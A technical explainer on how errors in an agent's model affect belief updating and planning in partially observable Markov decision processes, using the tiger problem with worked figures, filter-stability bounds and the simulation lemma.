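# Planning with a wrong model: how errors in an agent's model of its environment affect its decisions under partial observability

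## The agent's model, the true environment and the gap between them

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of its environment. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and researchers in operations research and then in artificial intelligence adopted it. Its applications include robot navigation, aircraft collision avoidance, the care of patients with heart disease and the conservation of Sumatran tigers, which are hard to detect.

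An agent that cannot fully observe its environment relies on an internal model of how the state changes, what the sensors report and what reward each action brings. It uses the model to infer from its observations which state it is probably in, and to compare the likely results of different actions. Much of the classical theory assumes the model is correct. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines the problem as finding the best behaviour given "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Few real agents have one, because their designers have simplified the model, guessed some of its numbers or estimated them from limited data.

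The true model is the set of rules the environment follows. The agent's model is the set of rules the agent uses to interpret observations and to plan. Any difference between them is called model mismatch.

### Belief, policy and value

Kaelbling and colleagues begin with a robot in an office building. The robot sometimes stays in place when it tries to move, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. One observation is not enough to determine where the robot is, so it has to remember something about its past actions and observations. A belief summarizes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as a probability for every possible state. For example, the robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of the fourth or seventh floor, but assign a small probability to the fifth.

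A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the belief or the history that produced it. Its value is the average total reward from following it, with later rewards counting for less.

In symbols, a POMDP has these parts:

- S, A and Ω, the sets of states, actions and observations;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′;
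- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
- γ, the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay;
- b₀, the initial belief.

After action a and observation o, the agent replaces its belief b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition rule. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. T and O in this filter come from the agent's model, so an error in either can enter the belief at every step.

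The value of a policy π in an environment that follows model M is

V(π; M) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where M generates the states and observations. Naming the model matters, because the same policy has one value in the true model and another in the agent's. Definitions of a policy differ slightly. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) has it choose actions from beliefs, and *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) has it choose them from histories of observations and actions. With a correct model the choice is a matter of taste, since the history fixes the belief. With a wrong model it is safer to think in histories, because two models can turn one history into two different beliefs.

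A planner that works on beliefs scores an action by its average reward under the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent might therefore seem able to earn more reward just by believing it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model and so matches the true probabilities of the states. This is a good answer, but it doesn't hold when the model is wrong.

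### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small example that has since become standard. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the safe door adds 10 to the agent's score, and opening the tiger's door subtracts 100. The agent may also listen, which subtracts 1 and tells it which door the tiger is behind, with 85% accuracy. After the agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind one of the doors at random and starts again.

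Opening a door at once is a poor choice because the average result is (10 − 100)/2 = −45. One report of "left" raises the belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, still a loss. A second report of "left" raises the belief to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970, which makes opening that door worth about 6.7. A report of "right" cancels a report of "left", so the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of reports for one side minus the number for the other.

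In the best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues found, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, and then opens the door with fewer reports. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the agent needed a difference of five. The best policy therefore depends on the sensor's accuracy, and an agent whose model has the wrong figure for it may act badly.

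### What the agent expects, what it gets and what it could have had

Suppose that an agent knows every rule of the game except this one number, which it takes to be 0.70.

| | True model M | Agent's model M̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | listening leaves the tiger in place; opening a door places it at random | the same |
| Observations | report right with probability 0.85 | report right with probability 0.70 |
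| Rewards | −1, +10, −100 | the same |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | the same |
| Initial belief | 0.5 for each door | the same |

Write π* for the best policy in the true model and π̂ for the policy that the agent plans with its own. Three values then matter. V(π̂; M̂) is what the agent expects to earn, V(π̂; M) is what it earns in reality, and V(π*; M) is what the best policy would earn there. Two differences follow from them:

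planning loss = V(π*; M) − V(π̂; M)

forecast error = V(π̂; M̂) − V(π̂; M)

Planning loss is never negative, because no policy can do better than the best one. Forecast error is positive when the agent overestimates how well it will do and negative when it underestimates this.

The tiger problem is small enough to work these out by hand. Take a policy that waits for a lead of k, and let p be the accuracy of listening. The door that the agent opens is safe with probability q = pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). Let D be the average discount that has built up by the time the agent opens a door. Listening until then costs (1 − D)/(1 − γ) on average, and afterwards the game starts again, so

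V = [ D(110q − 100) − (1 − D)/(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γD).

For p = 0.85 and k = 2, D is 0.873 and V is 19.4, the highest value any policy reaches in the true model. The table below gives the results for four agents, each of which assumes a different accuracy, when the true accuracy is 0.85.

| Accuracy in the agent's model | When the agent opens a door | Expects | Earns | Planning loss | Forecast error |
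|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | never | −20.0 | −20.0 | 39.4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | at a lead of 4 | −7.7 | 8.6 | 10.7 | −16.3 |
| 0.85 | at a lead of 2 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | at a lead of 2 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 0 | 23.8 |

The agent that believes its hearing is 95% accurate expects more than twice the reward it receives, but it loses nothing by this error because the policy it derives from its wrong model happens to be the right one. The agent that believes the reports are random never opens a door, because it expects no benefit from doing so. It receives a reward of −1 at every step, exactly as it predicts, so it can never detect its error from its rewards. It could detect the error from its observations, because two successive reports about the same tiger agree 74.5% of the time, while its model predicts 50%.

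The two quantities have a definite relation all the same. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives it for problems with a visible state, and the algebra carries over:

planning loss ≤ [V(π*; M) − V(π*; M̂)] + [V(π̂; M̂) − V(π̂; M)]

The last bracket is the forecast error, and the other is the amount by which the agent's model undervalues the best policy. An agent can lose by overrating the policy it chose or by underrating one it rejected, and experience with the chosen policy tests only the forecast for that policy. For example, the coin-flip agent's model values waiting for a lead of two at −185.4 instead of 19.4, so the agent never tries waiting. The inequality is loose here because it allows a loss of 204.7, while the true loss is 39.4.

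Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, ran a similar test by simulation, with a true accuracy of 0.85 and 2,500 episodes per setting. Each episode ended when the agent opened a door. A planner that assumed the correct accuracy opened the safe door 99.6% of the time and earned 5.36 per episode. One that assumed 0.70 did about as well, at 99.4% and 5.20, but one that assumed 0.95 fell to 97.0% and 3.92.

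Overrating the sensor did the harm in their experiment, whereas underrating it did in the table above. The difference comes from the rules of the game. When the game ends at the first opening, a little extra listening only subtracts its fee from the score, and a lead of three is best, finding the safe door 99.5% of the time and earning 5.2 on average, against 97.0% and 4.0 for a lead of two. When the game goes on, extra listening also delays every later prize, and a lead of two is best. The measured results are close to these two pairs of figures. It seems that the error in the model mattered only where it changed which lead the agent used, and that the smaller differences between settings are due to chance.

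### Where mismatch comes from

The wrong accuracy figure is the simplest kind of mismatch, because the model has the right form but a wrong number. The initial belief can be wrong in the same way. In *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2024) describe an observer who starts from the wrong prior and therefore computes wrong beliefs afterwards, although under suitable conditions later observations correct the error.

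A missing state variable is harder to notice. Suppose the tiger is restless in half of the rounds, when every report is right, and drowsy in the other half, when only 70% are. The average accuracy is still 85%, so an agent that checks this number finds no error. But its model has no variable for the tiger's mood, which no single accuracy figure can replace, and it treats successive reports as independent. When the first two reports agree, the agent gives them a 97.0% chance of being right. The true chance is 94.3%, which lowers the expected reward for opening a door from 6.7 to 3.7. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) considers the problem inherent to any agent with local senses, because regions outside its view keep affecting the region inside it.

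Some mismatch is deliberate. The same paper defines a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment will change, as a compression of the world under limited computing power, which means the model omits some details. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) studies a common example, in which the designer divides a continuous range of states into cells and represents each cell by one point. Smaller cells make the model more accurate but increase the size of the planning problem.

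An agent's model can also be wrong because the agent has too little data. If the agent estimates the accuracy of its hearing from 20 reports, after learning which were right, the estimate has a standard error of 0.08, so a value of 0.77 or 0.93 would not be unusual. With 2,000 reports, the standard error is 0.008. *POMRL* (2022) studies planning with a transition model estimated from a fixed number of samples for each state and action. The part of the loss due to estimation goes to zero as that number grows.

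These causes need different remedies. More data improves a poor estimate but doesn't fix a missing variable or a coarse grid, because the agent only fits the best parameter values to a model of the wrong form. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, make this distinction within planning loss. They let the agent plan with a smaller discount factor than the one used to evaluate it, and split the loss into a bias from the shortened horizon and a variance from the approximate model. Only the variance shrinks with more data. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) makes a similar split for an agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent steps, separating errors from the short memory, from estimation and from stopping the planning computation early. The last error would remain even with a perfect model, so it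 is not a form of mismatch.

Finally, the environment may have changed since the agent got its model. Suppose 0.85 was once correct, but a noisy fan has since lowered the true accuracy to 0.70. The agent still opens at a lead of two and expects 19.4, but it now earns −45.7, while the best policy would earn −7.7. Old data are harmful here because they make the agent more certain of the outdated figure. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* raises a related concern that physical systems keep changing and that the events that matter most, such as rare failures that threaten safety, may never have occurred in the data.

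### A wrong policy, or a wrong belief as well

An agent uses its model both to update its belief and to plan, and an error in the model need not affect both. Demirci and colleagues distinguish two kinds of controller. In policy transfer, the controller updates its belief with the true model but takes its policy from an approximate one. An engineer may sensibly do this because a belief update is one application of Bayes' rule, while the best policy for a large POMDP may be too hard to compute, so the policy has to come from a smaller problem. Under full misspecification, the controller has only the approximate model and uses it for both. Demirci and colleagues call this the implementable case, and it applies to anyone who relies on a model learned from data.

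An incorrect filter can account for the whole loss. In the earlier example, the agent's model has an accuracy of 0.70 and the true accuracy is 0.85. Its policy keeps listening at a belief of 0.927 and opens at 0.967. With its own filter, the agent needs a lead of four to reach 0.967, and the delay causes a loss of 10.7. If the same policy uses a filter with the true accuracy, a lead of two produces a belief of 0.970, so the agent opens and the planning loss is zero. The same is true in the noisy fan case. With a correct filter, the outdated policy waits for a lead of four, which is optimal when hearing is that poor.

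This is because the certainty an agent needs before it opens a door depends mostly on the rewards, which are correct in both models. The accuracy of listening mostly determines how many reports the agent needs to become that certain. By contrast, a mistake in the reward function R never enters the belief update given above, so a perfect filter doesn't protect against it. In general, both kinds of controller lose some performance. Under full misspecification, the bounds of Demirci and colleagues contain an extra term for the error that builds up in the belief.

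### Measuring the distance between two models

Bounds of this kind need a number for how far apart two models are. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of outcomes,

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

In the tiger problem, listening gives a correct report with probability 0.85 in the true model and 0.70 in the agent's model. The probabilities of a wrong report are 0.15 and 0.30. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcome. Whole models can be compared by the largest distance over all states and actions, computed separately for transitions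 and observations.

The scale differs between papers. Demirci and colleagues, like Kara and Yüksel, leave out the factor of one half, so their distance runs from 0 to 2 and the example above comes to 0.30. Lefebvre and Durand use a sum of absolute differences, which also has a maximum of 2. A reader who compares the constants in two bounds without checking the scale can be wrong by a factor of two.

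A small distance between the agent's model and the true environment limits the loss, but the same distance can lead to different losses. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.70 when the true accuracy is 0.85 loses 10.7, while one that assumes 0.85 when the true accuracy is 0.70 loses 38.0. The distance is the same in both cases because the two models have only swapped roles.

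Total variation can also be too strict. Demirci and colleagues note that a model that puts all its probability on a finite grid is at the maximum total variation distance from any smooth distribution, however fine the grid, because the grid points together have probability 1 in the model and 0 under the smooth distribution. For such models they measure transition errors with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability has to move and goes to zero as the grid becomes finer.

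## How a wrong model distorts the agent's beliefs

The true model generates an agent's observations, and the agent interprets them with its own model. To keep the two apart, write T̂ and Ô for the transition and observation rules in the agent's model, and b̂ for the belief that the agent computes with them. After action a and observation o, the belief update introduced earlier takes three steps:

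1. Predict: b̂⁻(s′) = Σₛ T̂(s, a, s′) b̂(s)
2. Weight: w(s′) = Ô(s′, a, o) b̂⁻(s′)
3. Normalise: b̂′(s′) = w(s′) / Z, where Z is the sum of w over all states

The true rules T and O do not appear in these lines and affect the belief only through o, the observation that the environment produces. The correct belief, written b, is the one that an agent with the true model would reach from the same actions and observations.

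### Where each kind of error enters

An error in the transition rule affects the belief at every prediction, whereas a wrong initial belief enters only once, before the first prediction. Suppose that the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each report, and that an observer who only listens assumes it never moves. The observer hears "left" twice and then "right" twice. It weights old and new reports equally, so they cancel and its belief returns to 0.5. The correct belief puts the tiger on the right with probability 0.84, because the tiger may have moved since the first two reports. In general, an agent gives old evidence too much weight if its model underestimates how often the state changes, and too little if its model overestimates this.

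An error in the observation rule affects the weighting step. With two doors, each report for one side multiplies the odds on that side by p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy the agent assumes. This factor is 5.67 for an accuracy of 0.85 and 2.33 for an accuracy of 0.70. If the agent assumes 0.85 when the true accuracy is 0.70, it multiplies the odds by 32 after two matching reports. The correct factor is only 5.4 for two reports and 30 for four.

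Normalising removes information, though it adds no error of its own. Z is the probability the agent's model gave the observation before it arrived, and dividing by Z makes the new belief add up to 1 however badly every state fits. If two states are equally likely beforehand, and the model gives the observation a probability of one in a million in the first and one in a billion in the second, the new belief puts 99.9% on the first. An agent that keeps only this belief looks well informed, even though the observation was a strong reason to doubt its model.

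### Too few reports and too many

The tiger problem shows how a distorted belief affects decisions. An agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.85 opens a door at a lead of two, expecting a reward of 6.7. If the true accuracy is 0.70, the correct belief that the door is safe is only 0.845, and the expected reward from opening it is −7.1.

The number of reports changes as well. The average number needed for a lead of k is

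k(2q − 1)/(2p − 1),

where p is the true accuracy and q is the chance that the chosen door is safe. The table compares this agent with one that makes the opposite mistake. "Per step" divides the reward for a round by its number of steps, counting the opening as one, and applies no discount.

| | Assumes 0.85, truth is 0.70 | Assumes 0.70, truth is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens at a lead of | 2 | 4 |
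| Chance of the safe door: expected, actual | 0.970, 0.845 | 0.967, 0.999 |
| Reports per round: expected, actual | 2.7, 3.4 | 9.3, 5.7 |
| Reward from opening: expected, actual | 6.7, −7.1 | 6.4, 9.9 |
| Reward per round: expected, actual | 4.0, −10.5 | −2.9, 4.2 |
| Reward per step: expected, actual | 1.08, −2.37 | −0.28, 0.63 |
| Best possible reward per step | −0.28 | 1.08 |

The overconfident agent gets 2.1 less reward per step than the best policy, and the underconfident one gets 0.5 less. The overconfident agent also has the larger discounted loss, 38.0 compared with 10.7, as given earlier. It would do better if it never opened a door, which would give it a reward of −1 per step.

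The underconfident agent earns slightly more per round than an agent with the correct model, 4.2 against 4.0, because it almost never opens the tiger's door. It still does worse overall because it listens 5.7 times per round when 2.7 would be enough, and so plays fewer rounds.

Overconfidence in the sensor does more damage than distrust here because of the rewards. Opening a wrong door is 110 points worse than opening a right one, and the overconfident agent does so in 15.5% of rounds instead of the 3.0% it expects, which accounts for nearly 14 points per round. Three unnecessary reports lose the distrustful agent 3 points and some time, but make it slightly less likely to open a wrong door. If each report lost many points and a wrong door lost few, distrusting a good sensor would do more damage.

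A wrong observation rule also makes the agent misjudge the value of information. An overconfident agent overrates what it has already learned, so it underrates what it could still learn. For example, it can open a door at a lead of two or wait for a lead of three. In its model, waiting raises the chance of choosing the safe door from 0.970 to 0.995. That is worth 2.7 points for an average of 1.6 extra reports, or about 1.8 points per report. Each report takes 1 point off the score and uses a step that could go to the next round, which is worth 1.08 points in the agent's model. Together these exceed the gain from waiting, so the agent opens. In reality, waiting raises the chance from 0.845 to 0.927, which is worth about 3.1 points per extra report, and getting to the next round sooner has little value because the agent loses points on average.

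An agent that assumes its sensor has an accuracy of 0.99 opens a door after a single report, because in its model a second report adds almost nothing. If the true accuracy is 0.85, the agent loses an average of 7.5 points per round, although an agent with the correct model could gain points with the same sensor.

### When belief errors fade

An agent computes each belief from the previous one, so over many steps its errors could accumulate until the belief is useless, or the agent could forget them as fast as they arise. Let e(t) be the average total variation distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the agent's belief and the correct belief after t steps. Suppose for now that the observation rule is right and the transition rule is wrong, and let ε be the largest distance between the predictions of T and T̂ from the same belief.

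By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two predictions is at most the distance between Tb and Tb̂ plus the distance between Tb̂ and T̂b̂. The second distance is at most ε. The first is an old error that has passed through the true transition rule, and it can only stay the same or shrink. How much it shrinks depends on the Dobrushin coefficient of T, which measures how far different states lead to the same successors:

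δ(T) = min over pairs of states s₁, s₂ of Σ min(T(s₁, s′), T(s₂, s′)), summed over s′.

Dobrushin's coefficient, δ, is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the present one, and 0 if some two states have no successor in common. *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) gives an example with three states whose rows of transition probabilities are (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first two rows overlap least, by 1/3, so δ = 1/3. Prediction multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most 1 − δ, which is 2/3 here. Some authors instead define the coefficient as the largest distance between rows, as in *Exponential forgetting of smoothing distributions for pairwise Markov models* (2021), so a smaller value guarantees that prediction brings beliefs closer together.

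The observation comes next. Let c be the largest factor by which weighting and normalising can multiply the average error. Then

e(t+1) ≤ c[(1 − δ) e(t) + ε] = k e(t) + m, with k = c(1 − δ) and m = cε.

Applying this inequality t times gives

e(t) ≤ kᵗ e(0) + m(1 + k + k² + … + kᵗ⁻¹).

If k is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero over time and the sum in brackets stays below 1/(1 − k), so the long-run error is at most m/(1 − k). *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026) proves a recursion of this form, with a long-run bound of ε/(1 − k) when observations do not increase the average error. If k is 1 or more, the argument gives no long-run bound, though the error may still stay small.

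### What an observation does to an error

In fact, c can exceed 1, which means that evidence can move the two beliefs further apart on average. McDonald and Yüksel give an example in which the correct belief over three states is (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) and the agent's is (0.20, 0.65, 0.15), a distance of 0.15. After both beliefs are updated correctly on one observation, the average distance is 0.186. One of the possible observations rules out the third state. All the probability then moves to the first two states, where the beliefs disagree most because the agent gives the first state four times its correct probability.

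McDonald and Yüksel prove that c is at most 2 − δ(O), where δ(O) is the same overlap computed for the observation probabilities. The effect of the filter's starting point therefore shrinks exponentially whenever (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(O)) is below 1. A transition overlap above one half is enough with any sensor. They point out that, oddly, this condition is easier to meet with a worse sensor. The bound on c is 1 for a sensor that reports pure noise (overlap 1) and 2 for a perfect sensor (overlap 0), although one perfect observation would remove the whole error. The proof uses a triangle inequality that does not account for what the agent learns.

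Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.25 before each report, but a listening observer assumes the probability is 0.20. Then δ(T) = 0.5 and ε = 0.05. The reports have an accuracy of 0.85, so their overlap is 0.3 and c is at most 1.7. This gives k = 0.85 and m = 0.085, and the bound on the long-run error is 0.57, which is nearly useless.

With only two doors, a report multiplies the average error by exactly p(1 − p)/(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the agent's model assigns to hearing "left". P always lies between 0.15 and 0.85, so this factor never exceeds 1. It is 0.51 when the agent is undecided and approaches 1 when the agent is nearly certain. With c = 1, the long-run bound drops to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. This is close to the actual difference, since the beliefs of two observers who start from the same belief and hear the same reports never differ by more than 0.07 in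 this example.

González and colleagues extend this kind of improvement to general problems. They derive an exact formula for the average change in distance at an observation, and use it to identify cases in which observations reduce the error even though the transitions alone would not. In one case, which resembles the tiger results, the correct and assumed predictions are both bell curves on a line. If the agent's curve is at least as wide as the correct one, an observation doesn't increase the average error, however far apart the centres are. This isn't guaranteed if the agent's curve is too narrow, meaning that the agent is too sure of its prediction.

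### Errors that return at every step

A similar recursion appeared earlier in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013), first presented in 1998. The agent in that paper has the right model but cannot store the full belief, for example a joint distribution over the positions of all the cars on a freeway. After each update, the agent replaces the belief with a simpler one that treats the cars as independent. This adds a new error at every step, much as a wrong transition rule does.

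Boyen and Koller measured the error by relative entropy, the average of log(b/b̂) under the correct belief b. An observation never increases this error on average, so c is 1. They proved that prediction multiplies the error by at most 1 − δ, where δ is the overlap defined above, which they call the minimal mixing rate. If each simplification adds at most ε, the average error never exceeds ε/δ. For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.05 after any number of steps.

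This result is weaker when δ is tiny, as it can be in a large system. Boyen and Koller consider N independent switches, each of which flips with probability 0.1 per step. A single switch has an overlap of 0.2. For 20 switches together the overlap is at most 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, because a state with every switch on and a state with every switch off share almost no likely successors. The bound then allows an error thousands of times larger than ε. Boyen and Koller recover the rate of 0.2 for an agent whose simplified belief treats the switches as independent, even if the correct belief does not. The guaranteed rate falls again when the parts of a system influence one another, and it falls fastest when one part influences many others.

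Mixing is also a hard condition to meet when the agent chooses its actions. McDonald and Yüksel extend their theorem to such agents by taking the smallest overlap over all actions, so every action has to mix the states. In the original tiger problem, opening a door has an overlap of 1, because the game then places the tiger at random and the old belief no longer matters. Listening has an overlap of 0, because the tiger doesn't move. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing, and any forgetting during a round has to come from the reports.

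Enough reports can outweigh a wrong starting belief. Suppose an agent starts a round with a belief of 0.9 that the tiger is on the left, when 0.5 is correct. After hearing two more reports for the right than for the left, it gives the right a probability of 0.78, when the correct figure is 0.97. With a lead of four, the two figures are 0.991 and 0.999. The wrong start changes the odds by the same factor in both cases, but the larger lead outweighs it by more.

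Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove a general result of this kind. They call a problem observable with constant λ if the observation probabilities predicted from any two beliefs differ by at least λ times as much as the beliefs do. A sensor that gives the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has λ = 1/2. If an agent starts with equal probabilities for all S states, its average error after t steps is at most S(1 − λ⁴)ᵗ, on the scale from 0 to 2. This bound holds for any transition rule, as long as the agent knows the rule. They argue that a condition on the sensors is more practical than one on the transitions, because a designer can often add or improve sensors but can seldom change the transitions.

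In the tiger problem, λ is 2p − 1. The formula guarantees an error below 0.1 after 11 reports if the accuracy is 0.85, but an accuracy of 0.70 requires 116. The guarantee therefore depends strongly on the sensor's accuracy, although forgetting is usually much faster than in these worst cases.

### A wrong start and a wrong model

In the recursion, a wrong initial belief affects only e(0), which k shrinks at every step, while a wrong model contributes m again at every step. Chigansky and van Handel (2007), in *Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon*, prove that the two kinds of error separate in the same way for systems that change in continuous time. Their bound on the average squared error has one term for the initial belief, which disappears in the long run, and two that remain, one for the transition rates and one for the observation function.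 The result covers errors in the sensor model, which the recursion above left out, but it requires that the system can jump directly from any state to any other.

In the tiger problem, an agent that wrongly starts the first round with a 0.9 probability that the tiger is on the left is misled only in that round, because it knows that the game then places the tiger at random. If the agent instead wrongly believes that the game puts the tiger back on the left 90% of the time, it has made a transition error and starts every round with the same false belief.

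The agent may also act before its observations have corrected a wrong initial belief. After a single report of "left", the agent that started at 0.9 has a belief of 0.981 and opens the right-hand door, expecting a reward of 7.9. The correct belief is 0.85, which gives an expected reward of −6.5. More reports would have corrected the belief, but the agent judged that they weren't worth the penalty for getting them.

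In *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability*, McDonald and Yüksel (2022) distinguish three ways a wrong initial belief harms an agent. First, the agent makes worse decisions at the start. Second, those decisions may leave the environment in a worse state than the best policy would have, and this harm remains even if the agent acts perfectly from then on. For example, a robot that drives off a ledge because of a wrong initial belief gains little from later learning where it is. Third, any error left in the belief continues to affect later decisions. Forgetting the initial belief removes only this third harm.

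How much the early costs matter depends on the objective. *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2023) considers an agent that minimizes its average cost per step over an unlimited time. If the filter forgets its starting point under every policy, and the best achievable average is the same from every starting point, then a policy designed for the wrong initial belief is still optimal. This guarantee does not extend to an agent that discounts future costs, because early costs carry the most weight.

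A wrong initial belief can do harm even when it seems almost right. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) describes an agent that has to guess a hidden position, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its penalty is the squared error of its guess. Half the time the sensor sends the exact position, and otherwise it fails and sends 0. The agent's model replaces position 0 with 1/n, for some large n.

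In the agent's model, a reading of 0 can only mean that the sensor failed, so the agent guesses about 1/2. In reality, a working sensor also sends 0 from position 0, so the best guess is 1/3. As n grows, the assumed position gets arbitrarily close to the true one, but the agent's average cost approaches 3/16 instead of the achievable 1/6. The paper presents 3/16 as the best cost under the assumed prior, but that cost approaches 1/8, and 3/16 is the true cost of the resulting policy. The paper's conclusion still holds, and the error looks worse for the agent, which expects a lower cost than is achievable and incurs a higher one. Kara and Yüksel show that an error that is small in total variation has a small effect, but here the total variation distance between the two priors remains 1/2 as n grows.

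### Observations that the model calls impossible

All these results assume that the agent can carry out the update. The update fails if its model gives the observation zero probability in every state the agent considers possible, because every weight and Z are then zero and the third step of the filter divides zero by zero. For example, an observer that assumes its hearing is perfect becomes certain of one side after the first report. If the second report indicates the other side, no state fits both reports. With a true accuracy of 0.85, the first two reports disagree 25.5% of the time.

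The theorems exclude such cases by assumption. González and colleagues require every state to give every observation some probability. McDonald and Yüksel instead require the agent's initial belief to give positive probability to everything that the true one does. They need these assumptions because weighting multiplies each state's probability, so only a transition, not an observation, can raise a probability from zero. Relative entropy is infinite for a belief that rules out a possible state, so Boyen and Koller's bound fails there too. Boyen and Koller also warn that the error can be large after a very unlikely series of observations, even though the average error is small.

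Many practical agents run into the problem sooner because they use a particle filter, which represents the belief by a finite sample of states, called particles. The filter moves each particle by simulating a transition, weights it by the probability of the observation, and then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. If the observation has zero probability under every particle, all the weights are zero and the agent has no belief left. This can happen even with a correct model. A state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 particles, and if it is the true state, there may be no particle consistent with the observation. With a wrong model, the sample may contain only states that the environment left long ago.

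The most common repair is to mix a little random noise into the sensor model, which gives every observation a small probability in every state and so keeps Z above zero. The agent then learns less from good evidence. For example, if the agent that assumes perfect hearing is given a 10% chance that a report is random, its assumed accuracy falls to 0.95, and it waits for a lead of two reports instead of opening a door after one. If its hearing really is perfect, its reward falls from 4.5 to 2.7 per step. If the true accuracy is 0.85, its reward rises from −3.75 to 1.08. The designer therefore has to judge how far to trust the sensor when choosing the amount of noise. A very small amount prevents the division by zero but doesn't improve the decisions.

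Designers can add noise to the model's transitions so that no state stays ruled out for good. In a particle filter, this may mean shifting the particles slightly at random or scattering a few new ones over the whole state space. The agent can then recover if the environment has changed state in a way the original model doesn't allow. But its belief is always somewhat too spread out, and in a large state space most of the scattered particles land far from the true state. Using more particles fills gaps in the sample but takes more computation, and it can't help when an observation has zero probability under the model in every state.

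Some programs act only after the failure. They may skip the observation and keep the prediction, which is harmless if the sensor had a momentary fault. But if the model is wrong, the agent is ignoring evidence that contradicts it, and may keep doing so. Resetting the belief to a broad distribution is safer in that case, but the agent loses everything it had learned and has to gather that information again.

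In a more careful design, the agent records Z and compares it with the values that its model predicts. The comparison is necessary because a small Z alone is weak evidence of a wrong model. A camera, for example, can produce so many different images that each is improbable under any model. A run of values well below the predicted range suggests that the model is wrong before any update fails, and the agent can then switch to a cautious policy or ask for help. If the threshold is too strict, the agent stops for harmless coincidences, but if it is too lax, the agent continues with a false belief.

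## How much performance a wrong model can cost

The losses given so far for the tiger problem are exact, but computing them required knowing the true accuracy of listening. A designer usually knows only a limit on the model's error, such as a manufacturer's tolerance for a sensor or the margin of error of an estimate. A worst-case bound converts that limit into a figure that the planning loss cannot exceed, whichever model within the limit is the true one.

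### Two runs that drift apart

The simplest bound applies to an agent that sees the state. Let ε be the largest value, over all states and actions, of the total variation distance (on a scale from 0 to 1) between the true and assumed transition probabilities. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent's model of them is correct.

Now run the same policy from the same state in both models. If two distributions are a distance ε apart, one can draw an outcome from each in such a way that the outcomes agree with probability 1 − ε. Two runs that draw their next states like this stay together for t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. While they are together, the policy chooses the same actions and earns the same rewards in both. After they part, the rewards can differ by up to 1 per step. The chance that they have parted by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is never more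 than tε, so

|V(π; M) − V(π; M̂)| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ · tε = γε/(1 − γ)².

This result, known as the simulation lemma, goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which uses it for agents that explore an unknown environment and improve their estimates as they try each action more often. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice in the bound because a longer future gives the runs more chances to diverge and more steps in which to differ afterwards. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 380ε.

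For larger errors the sum is too pessimistic, because tε can exceed 1. If ε is 0.1, then tε is 1.5 after 15 steps, although the chance that the runs have parted is at most 0.79. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* keeps the expression (1 − ε)ᵗ and obtains

|V(π; M) − V(π; M̂)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

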